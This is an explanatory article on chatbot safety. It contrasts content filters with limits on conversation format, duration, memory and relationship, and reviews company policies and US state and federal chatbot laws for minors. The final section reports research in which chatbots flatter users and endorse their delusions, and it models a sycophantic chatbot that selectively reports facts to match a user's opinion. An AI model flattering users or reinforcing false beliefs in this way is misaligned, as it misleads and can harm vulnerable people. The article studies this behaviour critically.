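# Restricting open-ended conversation with chatbots as a safety measure

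## What restricting open-ended conversation means, and how it differs from content filtering

Character.AI lets people chat with AI-generated characters, many of them written by other users. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end free-form chat for users under 18, who made up about a tenth of its 20 million users. It said it made the decision because of questions from regulators and the press, some about the content teenagers might see and others about how open-ended chat in general might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly" (statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens*, 2025).

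Chatbot companies have mostly tried to catch harmful messages, such as encouragement to self-harm or sexual content sent to a child. Character.AI instead removed open-ended conversation for one group of users, regardless of what anyone wrote. Milder versions of this restriction now exist in general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and in companion chatbots, which people use to sustain a friendship, a romance or something similar.

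The company gave a question as its reason, and no finding. Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that its announcement left out the lawsuits accusing it of harming minors, and Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that it was one of seven companies whose effects on children the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating. Legal pressure explains the timing at least as well as any new evidence about open-ended chat would. The worry may be sound all the same. (The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the platform stayed open while a court supervised the search for a buyer.)

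### Filters and scope limits

Open-ended conversation is chat in which the user can raise any topic and no task or script ends the exchange. A company that wants to make it safer can filter individual messages or restrict the conversation itself.

A content filter is a rule or classifier that blocks or changes particular messages because of their content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filtering model that anyone can download and run. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text. The model returns a judgement on where the text falls under the policy, along with its reasoning, and the developer decides whether to block the message, replace it, or let it through. Older classifiers are not given the policy. Instead, engineers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier infers a boundary from them. Such classifiers are fast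 and cheap to run, but they must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI uses both. For subjects such as self-harm, a small classifier first picks out text that touches on the subject, and a slower reasoning model then examines it.

A content filter can check one user message, one reply or a whole chat. Critics often write as if every filter checked one message at a time. Safety testing does mostly work that way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI companionship, notes that a single message gives only partial information about whether someone's use has become compulsive or exclusive.

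A scope limit restricts the kind, format, length or purpose of conversation that a service allows, regardless of what the individual messages contain. It sets in advance which conversations are possible, for example by capping them at two hours. A content filter makes a decision about each message as it comes, sometimes taking into account the messages before it. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether a user can get around the measure by rewording a message, which may work against a filter but cannot extend a time cap.

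### Six kinds of scope limit

Limits on format, duration and memory need no inspection of the messages.

Character.AI restricted the format of teens' interactions by replacing open-ended chat with Stories, which it released on the day it withdrew chat. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. The AI narrates, and the user steers the story by choosing among branches. The user can replay it for a different outcome. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes Stories as more customisable than the usual visual novel, but without the back-and-forth of the chatbots. Dataconomy quoted the company as offering Stories "in lieu of open-ended chat".

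Duration limits restrict how long the user may talk. In the weeks before Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat for under-18s, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. Break reminders, such as those ChatGPT shows in long sessions, are not duration limits because the user can dismiss them and keep talking.

A memory limit restricts what the chatbot carries over from one conversation to the next. For example, OpenAI's parental controls let a parent disable memory and chat history on a teenager's account (*OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit*). Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) explain why this might matter in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. When a chatbot stores details about a user and draws on them later, separate chats can feel like a shared history, and a forgotten detail can then feel like damage to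 a relationship instead of a technical fault.

Limits on relationship, function and topic are different because the service can apply them only after a person or a program has judged what the messages mean.

A relationship limit restricts the role a chatbot may take with the user, such as friend or romantic partner. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. The company already blocked romantic or sexualised role-play, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot should not use romantic language, imply that it has feelings or consciousness, or encourage emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other parts of life. The chatbot should also avoid terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and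 should not call itself a friend, according to a company representative quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. These rules describe how OpenAI intends the chatbot to behave. A watchdog group that tested it found that it still talked to teenagers like a friend, Chatterjee reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

Function limits rule out a purpose, such as therapy. A company can instead limit a chatbot to one stated purpose, such as homework help or customer service, which makes it a task-bounded chatbot. ChatGPT's Study Mode is a partial example. It leads a student through a problem with questions and steps, and a parent or teenager can set Study Hours during which it is on by default.

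A topic limit bars a subject from conversation. It is the kind of restriction closest to ordinary content filtering, and the same tools work for both. OpenAI's example for gpt-oss-safeguard is a video-gaming forum that wants to identify posts about cheating in the game. Such posts may be harmless, but the forum's owners have a rule about the subject.

### Limits on the user and limits on the place

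Some limits depend on who the user is. OpenAI places an account in ChatGPT for Teens if the holder states an age between 13 and 17, or if the company's software estimates that the holder is under 18. An adult who types the same words as a teenager gets the ordinary version.

Such limits depend on age assurance, which means establishing a user's age through self-declaration, an estimate based on face or behaviour, or document verification. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* noted that OpenAI admits its automated systems make mistakes. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI promised to apply the under-18 version when a user's age is in doubt and to give adults ways to prove their age.

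Other limits depend on where people use the chatbot. An airline's customer-service chatbot will refuse to tell a bedtime story whether the user is an adult or a child, so nobody has to establish the user's age. But such a limit applies in only one place, and a user who wants the story can open another app (displacement). Limits based on who the user is can also lead to displacement, as well as to circumvention, where the user gets the restricted conversation on the same service, for instance by giving a false date of birth.

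Restricting who can use a chatbot doesn't change it for everyone else. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs suing Character.AI, raised this objection with Nolan. She welcomed the withdrawal as a first step, but said the company had not changed the design features that foster emotional dependence in both adults and children.

### One conversation under four rules

A hypothetical case shows how the two measures differ. A 15-year-old who has just moved to a new town opens a companion app at nine in the evening and starts an adventure story in which the chatbot plays a ship's navigator. They exchange 60 messages, 30 from each side. In the first ten, they steer through a storm. In message 11, the teenager mentions having eaten lunch alone again, and the chatbot asks what happened. By message 25, they have left the story and are talking only about school. In message 34, the chatbot says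 it is glad the teenager came back tonight. In message 41, the teenager mentions turning down a cousin's invitation in order to stay and talk, and the chatbot thanks them for the company. At the end, they agree to talk at the same time the next day.

Few readers would object to any one of these messages, and a kind friend could have written most of the navigator's lines. Any harm would come from the messages accumulating, perhaps only by the fortieth such evening. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), a paper on detecting escalation in chatbot conversations, says that bad outcomes often emerge without any toxic or abusive language. There may also be no harm. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an automated screen had classed as relevant to teenagers. The writers described comfort, recognition and practice for difficult relationships, but also dependence and the loss of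 other company. Reddit posts cannot show how common either experience is.

A filter that checks one message at a time passes all 60 messages in the teenager's chat. A filter that checks the whole chat could do better if someone has written a policy that covers the pattern. It might flag message 41, where the teenager gives up an evening with a cousin. The developer must then decide how the chatbot responds to a flag. For example, it could encourage the teenager to visit the cousin and then continue the conversation.

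A ban on romantic roleplay would not change this conversation, because it contains no romance. The broader rules in ChatGPT for Teens would change some of the wording. The navigator could not say it was glad the teenager had returned, since that implies it has feelings. It could still ask about lunch and reply immediately, every night, for as long as the teenager liked. Plainer wording may weaken the attachment less than hoped. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

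The guided story changes the conversation the most. The storm becomes a series of choices about whether to reef the sails or run for harbour, and the format has no place for message 11. The teenager could still write a premise about a lonely newcomer, but the navigator would not then ask about the real lunch. The format removes the kind reply along with the possible dependence. That is a loss for a teenager who has nobody else to tell, and this is the user the limit is meant to protect.

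The effect of a two-hour cap depends on the pace of the conversation. If each message and its reply take two minutes, the 30 exchanges last an hour and the cap has no effect. If they take five minutes, the full conversation would last two and a half hours, so the cap ends it after 24 exchanges, at message 48, and removes the last 12 messages. By then the teenager has already turned down the cousin. The teenager and the chatbot can resume the next evening, with whatever the app stored from the first, unless a memory limit prevents it. The cap does limit total use to 14 hours a week, however attached the user has become.

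### Hard cases

The distinction between restricting open-ended conversation and filtering content is clear for a cap or a guided story, but harder to draw when a service enforces a scope limit by judging text.

A ban on romantic conversation is a scope limit even when a content filter enforces it, because the developer wants no conversation of that kind, however mild the wording. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on romantic or violent role-play, which developers can use to filter messages in real time. A ban enforced this way will fail in the ways that filters fail. It can miss a courtship that proceeds by hints, and it can stop a pupil who is rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet*. Character.AI had earlier pursued the same aim with a separate model for under-18s, which TechRadar's *Character.AI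 won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described as having narrower guardrails against romantic or suggestive exchanges. The company later withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s anyway.

Even a perfect romance classifier would not flag the navigator's conversation. Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientist at everyone.AI, one of the outside organisations that advised OpenAI on the policies. She called content policies "an important first step" towards work on how a model's behaviour affects risks over time. Her organisation has also written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

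A crisis response that ends the chat is a content filter rather than a scope limit, even though it stops the conversation altogether, because it is triggered by what the user writes, such as a message about suicide. Until then, the user can talk about anything for any length of time, and a user who never mentions their distress won't trigger it. OpenAI's principles for under-18s prescribe a gentler response, in which ChatGPT urges a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. This also responds to content, but the two measures could affect someone in danger very differently, because ending the chat may end the only contact they have that night.

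The homework tutor is the reverse case. Suppose a student writes that they cannot face the algebra because their boyfriend has just left them. A harm filter passes the message because it is harmless, but a strictly task-bounded tutor declines to discuss the breakup because it falls outside the job. The service uses a classifier or an instruction to the model to identify the topic, just as a filter might, but the test is whether the message is on-task rather than whether it is harmful. The boundary is not exact. A tutor that offers a sentence of sympathy, suggests talking to a friend or parent and returns to the algebra has stayed within its job. If it asks what happened and the conversation continues for 40 messages, the service is providing open-ended conversation, even if it is called a tutor.

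Conversation restrictions and content filtering overlap in practice wherever a rule depends on meaning. Limits on relationship, function and topic rely on judgements about text, so they can be no more reliable than those judgements. A filter can also work like a conversation restriction. If it takes the whole conversation as input, it can respond to a pattern that no single message contains, and in principle it could count the messages and enforce a cap.

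Researchers are building filters of this broader sort. *CompanionSafe* (2026) reports tests of chatbots at four conversation lengths in 1,300 settings, each combining a user persona, a companion character and a scenario. Strong language models and existing filters remained vulnerable to harms specific to companionship, and the risk rose with conversation length. The researchers then used the failures to train a filter for companion chatbots. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) goes further and considers how to choose each reply according to where the relationship with that user may be heading, which it treats as an unsolved problem.

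If such filters worked well, they would achieve much of what scope limits are meant to achieve, but they would still have to recognise a harmful conversation as it happened. A guided story or a daily cap doesn't require this, which is its main attraction for a company that doesn't trust its detectors. Because it doesn't distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones, it also restricts a teenager who only wants to tell a story about getting a ship through a storm.

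## What companies and laws restrict, and for whom

Companies introduced the first limits on open-ended conversation and can withdraw them at any time. In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that make some of these limits compulsory, and several bills in Congress would do so nationally. The rules differ on which products count as companions, which users need protection and which part of a conversation carries the risk, so a chatbot could comply with one state's law and break the other's.

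### Company rules

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, mainly restricts the relationship between the chatbot and the user, with rules against romance, emotional dependence and the chatbot claiming to have feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team's method was to list the cues from a model that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026).

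These rules apply whether or not a parent is involved. Parental controls are separate, and both the parent and the teenager must opt in. A parent with a linked account can then set quiet hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, such as possible self-harm. Quiet hours prevent a teenager from chatting at set times but don't limit how long a chat can last at other times.

Meta bars teenagers from one type of product, its AI characters, unless a parent approves, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that opposes most of the laws described below. Anthropic's terms require anyone who signs up for Claude to be at least 18. This is the simplest of the three rules and also the broadest, because it denies a 16-year-old help with chemistry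 as well as companionship.

### California moves from reminders to time caps

California's first chatbot statute, SB 243, contained almost no scope limits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), and it took effect the following January. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Every operator needs a protocol for suicide and self-harm. An operator that knew a user was a minor also had to tell them they were talking to AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (California Assembly Committee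 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2023 (Wicks)*, 2026).

AB 1064, a bill from the same year, would have gone much further by prohibiting companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions. ITIF describes this as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s. It might have been one in practice, because developers can seldom show that a language model is incapable of a given output. Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to build on SB 243 instead.

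Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's terms and to bypassing the legislature, and the partners stopped the campaign. Two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, built on the measure's framework. AB 2023 stalled and went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September.

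SB 1119 keeps the earlier definition of a companion chatbot but replaces the rules for minors. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a service that admits under-18s must by default turn off push notifications and memory between conversations. It must also limit a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.

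Besides limiting duration and memory, the statute requires the operator to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device.

If each exchange between the hypothetical 15-year-old and the ship's navigator takes five minutes, the first one-hour session ends after 12 exchanges, at message 24, just as the conversation is shifting from the story to school. The statute sets no minimum break, so the teenager could return shortly afterwards and use the second hour. The cap covers all of one operator's companion chatbots combined, but the teenager could get two more hours on another company's app.

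*Adam's Law*, by two lawyers (Eichen and Leong, 2026), explains that an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. If it does the latter, an adult stays under the two-hour cap until the operator actually knows that the user is an adult. An operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, and avoids the risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls that apply to a service for children. Excluding teenagers, as Anthropic does, may therefore be the cheapest way to comply.

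The law exempts customer-service chatbots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. It also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use and employers that provide one to their own staff. Public prosecutors can sue to enforce it, as can a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf. AB 2023, as it stood in April, set civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

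### New York restricts the chatbot's manner

New York's law bars a list of features that make a chatbot seem like a companion, but it sets no time cap. The legislature passed it in June 2026 by 137–0 in the Assembly and 60–0 in the Senate, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

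The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is much wider than California's. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not it meets anyone's social needs. The definition "includes but is not limited to" chatbots that simulate a relationship.

The law then lists 12 "unsafe" features. Some concern content that an ordinary filter could catch, such as sexually explicit material or the promotion of suicide. Most of the others concern how the chatbot relates to the user. It may not:

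- suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority
- present outputs as its own opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions, unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.

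The navigator would break several of these rules because it is a fictional human and says it is glad that the teenager came back. Its question about lunch is harder to classify. The teenager raised the subject, so "What happened?" looks like a direct response, but "Did that make you sad?" might go beyond one. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined and leave open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

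The law's restrictions also apply to adults who have not proved their age, although news reports describe it as protecting children. An operator may provide the barred features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used a permitted method to establish this. A user's own statement that they are over 18 is not enough, but the operator may rely on a statement that the user is under 18. Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in place, an operator must offer more than one method, including one that requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

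The exemptions cover customer service, tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and systems that businesses use internally. Outside internal business use, a chatbot qualifies only if it cannot respond on other subjects. The law therefore exempts task-bounded chatbots, which cannot hold open-ended conversations, from the list of barred features.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each barred message counts separately, the navigator's welcome and its later message thanking the user for their company could cost the operator up to $50,000.

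### Three federal bills

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would require companies that offer companion chatbots to verify users' ages and exclude everyone under 18. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would give parents control over minors' chatbot accounts. Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. Users aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's verifiable consent to open an account, and the parent could later withdraw it. Companies would have to close existing teenage accounts that lack this consent. These duties would apply when a company knows a user's age or when the circumstances fairly imply it.

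The bill defines a chatbot as a system that converses "in an open-ended natural-language or multimodal manner", and excludes scripted systems, tools for a narrow purpose and educational products. It applies only to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so a company that puts one inside a search engine or social network could argue that its main product is something else.

The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, more closely resembles California's approach. It would require companies to treat every user as a child until they verified that the user was an adult. They could not knowingly or recklessly offer children a chatbot whose output promotes "primary reliance" on it for emotional support, or role-plays a relationship that materially interferes with real ones. Like SB 1119, the bill would forbid diagnosis and treatment except by regulated medical devices. It would not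 cover chatbots that cannot discuss subjects outside a narrow purpose. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff sponsored both this bill and the CHATBOT Act, but only the CHATBOT Act makes a teenager's access depend on a parent's consent.

None of the three had become law by late October 2026, when ABC News described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". The House had passed a broader package in June, the KIDS Act, which includes a chatbot bill that exempts shopping assistants on retail sites.

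### Therapy limits and rules abroad

Illinois restricts what a chatbot may be used for, whatever the user's age. A 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and bars those professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. These exemptions leave a wide gap for general-purpose assistants, because a user can describe a panic attack to a chatbot that is not advertised as a therapist.

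ITIF accepts that mental-health chatbots need standards but thinks they should be no stricter than those for human professionals. It prefers Utah's law, which requires licensed therapists to take part in developing and reviewing the chatbots.

Australia's industry codes, which the country's online-safety regulator registered in September 2025, are closer to content filtering. They require companion chatbots to keep sexual, suicide and self-harm material from under-18s, using age checks where necessary, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Rules of this kind would not limit how long our hypothetical navigator could talk. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that addressed the relationship between users and chatbots. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. It required a guardian's consent before a minor could use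 a chatbot for emotional companionship, and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

### Three products under three definitions

The definitions give different results for the same product. The table shows the results for a game character with dialogue generated by a language model, a homework tutor, and a general-purpose assistant that a teenager uses as a confidant.

| Product | California's SB 1119 | New York's law | CHATBOT Act |
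|---|---|---|---|
| Game character that discusses only the game | Exempt | Covered | Outside |
| Homework tutor that declines other subjects and remembers nothing | Probably outside | Unclear | Exempt |
| General-purpose assistant used as a confidant | Probably covered | Covered | Covered, if the chatbot is the service's main function |

Suppose the game character is an innkeeper who gives players directions to a dragon. California exempts a game character only if its replies stay with the game and it cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. An innkeeper who asks how school went would lose the exemption, and if it also remembered the answer, it could well count as a companion. New York has no exemption for games. If the innkeeper says its knees ache from the stairs, it is a fictional character suggesting that it is human and alive, which is the first feature on New York's list. The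 game company could reply that the character is separate from the AI system that generates its lines, and the attorney general can issue rules that might settle the point. An innkeeper with a fixed script would not be covered, even if it said the same things.

California has no general exemption for schoolwork, so coverage depends on whether the tutor could meet a pupil's social needs and sustain a relationship. A tutor that returns every conversation to algebra probably could not. If it remembers the pupil's exam nerves and asks about them each week, an operator would be unwise to assume that the law does not cover it.

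In New York, the tutor's operator could claim the exemption for research assistance, although the law does not mention education. If the claim failed, the tutor could not imply that it had a professional relationship with the pupil or authority over them, though teachers normally have both. Telling a pupil "You have a real gift for this" might also count as flattery. The CHATBOT Act avoids these problems by exempting products limited to education, even quite friendly ones.

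The most important case is an assistant used as a confidant, but none of the definitions depends on how a particular teenager uses it. California's test depends on what the product can do. Eichen and Leong conclude that a system can qualify without having been built for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when prompted, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. New York's definition covers all of them, whether or not they remember past conversations. The bill's text is plainly broader than Tech Times reported when it wrote that the law targets companion chatbots and leaves general-purpose assistants alone.

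From 2027, ChatGPT for Teens will probably need more than its current rules on romance and feelings. OpenAI lets parents turn memory off, but California will require it to be off for children until a parent turns it on, with somewhat looser rules for those aged 16 and 17. New York will bar the chatbot from using a teenager's personal information from earlier sessions, and its law has no provision for parental consent.

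### Should general-purpose assistants be exempt?

Technology companies have argued for narrower definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that the companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. In New York, companies warned that a broad definition could cover general-purpose assistants and homework helpers.

ITIF makes the most developed case for the distinction. It argues that rules against emotional attachment should apply to systems designed to simulate relationships. The original version of another federal bill, the CHAT Act, was presented as covering companion chatbots but would have also covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri. Complying with such rules costs a retailer money, even though its chatbot poses a negligible risk of dependence. ITIF approves of the revised CHAT Act, which sorts chatbots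 into tiers.

The argument works well for the retailer but badly for ChatGPT, because a teenager can confide in a general-purpose assistant even if nobody designed it as a friend. OpenAI evidently considers this likely enough to write rules about it. The case that lawmakers cite most directly also involves ChatGPT. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, answered its opponents by pointing to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The allegation does not establish the cause of his death, but it explains why sponsors would resist an exemption for the product at the centre of the complaint.

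Supporters have also answered companies by saying that the New York bill targets companion design and does not reach every chatbot. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the aim as stopping chatbots from simulating companionship through personification and emotional engagement. That is a fair description of most of the barred features, but not of the bill's definition, which covers an innkeeper character in a game as well as a virtual girlfriend.

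California's capability test is a more plausible compromise because it covers a talkative assistant with a good memory but not a shopping assistant. Its weakness is that its scope is uncertain, since nearly all general-purpose assistants will be capable of meeting someone's social needs as they become better at conversation and remember more.

### Access, parental choice and free speech

Critics also object to restrictions on products that these laws plainly cover. ITIF argues that companion chatbots offer support when no friend or relative is available, in a country short of mental-health professionals. It cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, which is evidence of demand but not of whether the advice helps. How much support teenagers would lose depends on the law. SB 1119 forbids a chatbot to encourage reliance on it for emotional support,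 but expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A teenager could still ask for help at midnight if they had not reached the two-hour limit, whereas the GUARD Act would remove their access to companion chatbots altogether.

Sponsors reply that waiting also does harm. In a statement from his office, State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, said lawmakers had seen the results of inaction on social media and that the stakes were "too high to make the same mistakes again". The statement also presents the California bills as a response to prolonged interactions between children and chatbots, which is an argument for a time cap in particular. Bores said legislators could no longer face New York parents and tell them that they were not taking their children's safety seriously. These replies support acting, but they do little to show that a particular definition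 or a two-hour limit is the right one.

Industry and child-advocacy groups also disagree about how strict the rules should be. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called AB 2023 "an important step in the right direction" (CalChamber's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026)) but opposed it unless legislators amended it. They considered its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the bill did too little.

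Critics of the CHATBOT Act disagree about how it affects parental choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to the bill as a uniform federal mandate on how families manage teenagers' access to AI. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, accepts that Congress should examine how minors use the technology but rejects the bill. ITIF also calls the bill flawed, but praises it for letting parents set time limits and adjust privacy settings. It is hard for a law to give parents more control and teenagers more privacy, and ITIF warns that records of a child's chats could reveal questions about sexuality or health to a parent who does not have the child's interests at heart.

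The objection about parental choice is weaker in California, where a parent can lengthen the daily limit or turn memory back on. It still applies to a teenager whose parents never link an account, perhaps because they don't know the setting exists. New York gives parents no such choice, so a mother who thinks a flattering story character would help her shy son cannot authorise one.

ITIF argues that a government probably violates the First Amendment when it decides what content is harmful to children, and that bans and time caps also restrict access to lawful speech. Adults who cannot or will not prove their age would lose access too. American courts are generally stricter with laws that single out speech for its content than with rules about its time, place or manner. A daily cap that applies regardless of topic should therefore be easier to defend than a rule against flattery or expressing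 opinions.

New York's law and the main duties in SB 1119 have not yet taken effect, so these arguments remain predictions about what courts will decide. In the best-known early ruling, which did not concern a statute of this kind, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. The May 2025 ruling came in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death. If other courts agree, much of the constitutional objection fails. If they disagree, New York could lose its rule on flattery but keep its rule on encouraging suicide, because its law provides that the remaining parts survive when a court strikes one down.

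## Why a conversation can do harm when every message passes the filter

A harmful conversation can get past a content filter in two ways. The filter may miss a harmful message, and a long conversation gives it many chances to do so. Or the filter may judge every message correctly and still block nothing, because no single message is harmful. Arguments for scope limits often conflate these two problems, but they need different remedies, since a better filter helps only with the first.

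### How small risks accumulate

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot writes a harmful reply in one turn out of 50, where a turn is one user message and one reply, and that the filter misses one harmful reply in 20. A harmful reply then reaches the user with probability q = 0.001 per turn. The chance of getting through n turns without one is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. That is about 1% after 10 turns, 3% after the 30 turns between the 15-year-old and the ship's navigator, and 63% after 1,000 turns. At 30 turns an evening, the teenager would reach 1,000 in about five weeks.

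| Chance per turn (q) | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Making the filter ten times better therefore reduces the risk by about as much as making the conversation ten times shorter.

The formula assumes that every turn carries the same risk, independent of the other turns. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models to stay safe over many turns, does not assume this, and shows only that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each turn. If q is 0.001, that limit is 1% over 10 turns, but it reaches 100% over 1,000 turns and is no longer informative.

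Real conversations break the assumption in several ways, some of which make the 63% too high. Harmful replies may come in clusters. If they come ten at a time, at the same average rate, a 1,000-turn conversation has only about a 10% chance of containing any, but an affected user gets ten. Risk also differs between users. The average rate would still be 0.001 per turn if one user in 100 got a harmful reply every ten turns on average and the other 99 never got one, however long they talked.

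The risk may also rise during a conversation, in which case a q measured in short tests is too low. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested chatbots on questions about self-treatment, found that 61% of conversations with a safe first reply later turned unsafe. If q changes from turn to turn, multiplying the chances of a safe reply at each turn gives the chance that the whole conversation stays safe. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does this to plot how long models stay safe.

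There is direct evidence that turns are not independent. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages, so the risk for these users was far above one in 1,000. Each endorsement also made another more likely. This effect halved within about two and a half of the chatbot's turns, but the chatbot often endorsed a delusion again before the effect had worn off. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the combined effect of their earlier endorsements multiplied the odds of another by more than seven.

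The researchers chose people who had come to harm, labelled the messages with an imperfect classifier and could not ethically run an experiment. The figures therefore describe how severe cases unfold and are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do suggest that some users get a long run of bad replies while most get none, a pattern the simple formula cannot represent.

Scope limits can reduce q or n. A time cap reduces n, mainly for the heaviest users. At five minutes per exchange, a two-hour cap cuts the teenager's evening from 30 turns to 24 and the risk from 3.0% to 2.4%. For someone who would otherwise talk for eight hours, it cuts the daily risk from about 9% to 2.4%. A narrower format should reduce q, because a user who mostly chooses among the branches of a story has fewer ways to steer it toward something harmful.

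If earlier replies influence later ones, that influence can continue when a user returns to the same chat after a capped session, because the chatbot can still read all the earlier text. Starting a new chat with memory turned off would probably do more to end a run of bad replies than an overnight pause.

### Harms that no message contains

Even if a filter blocked every harmful message and let everything else through, a user could still come to believe something false, grow dependent on the chatbot or lose touch with other people.

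False belief is the easiest of these to analyse mathematically. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a perfectly rational user talking to a flattering chatbot. The user starts undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe, which in this example they are. In each round:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
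2. The chatbot looks at two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of the facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a flattering one picks whichever best supports what she has just said.
4. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

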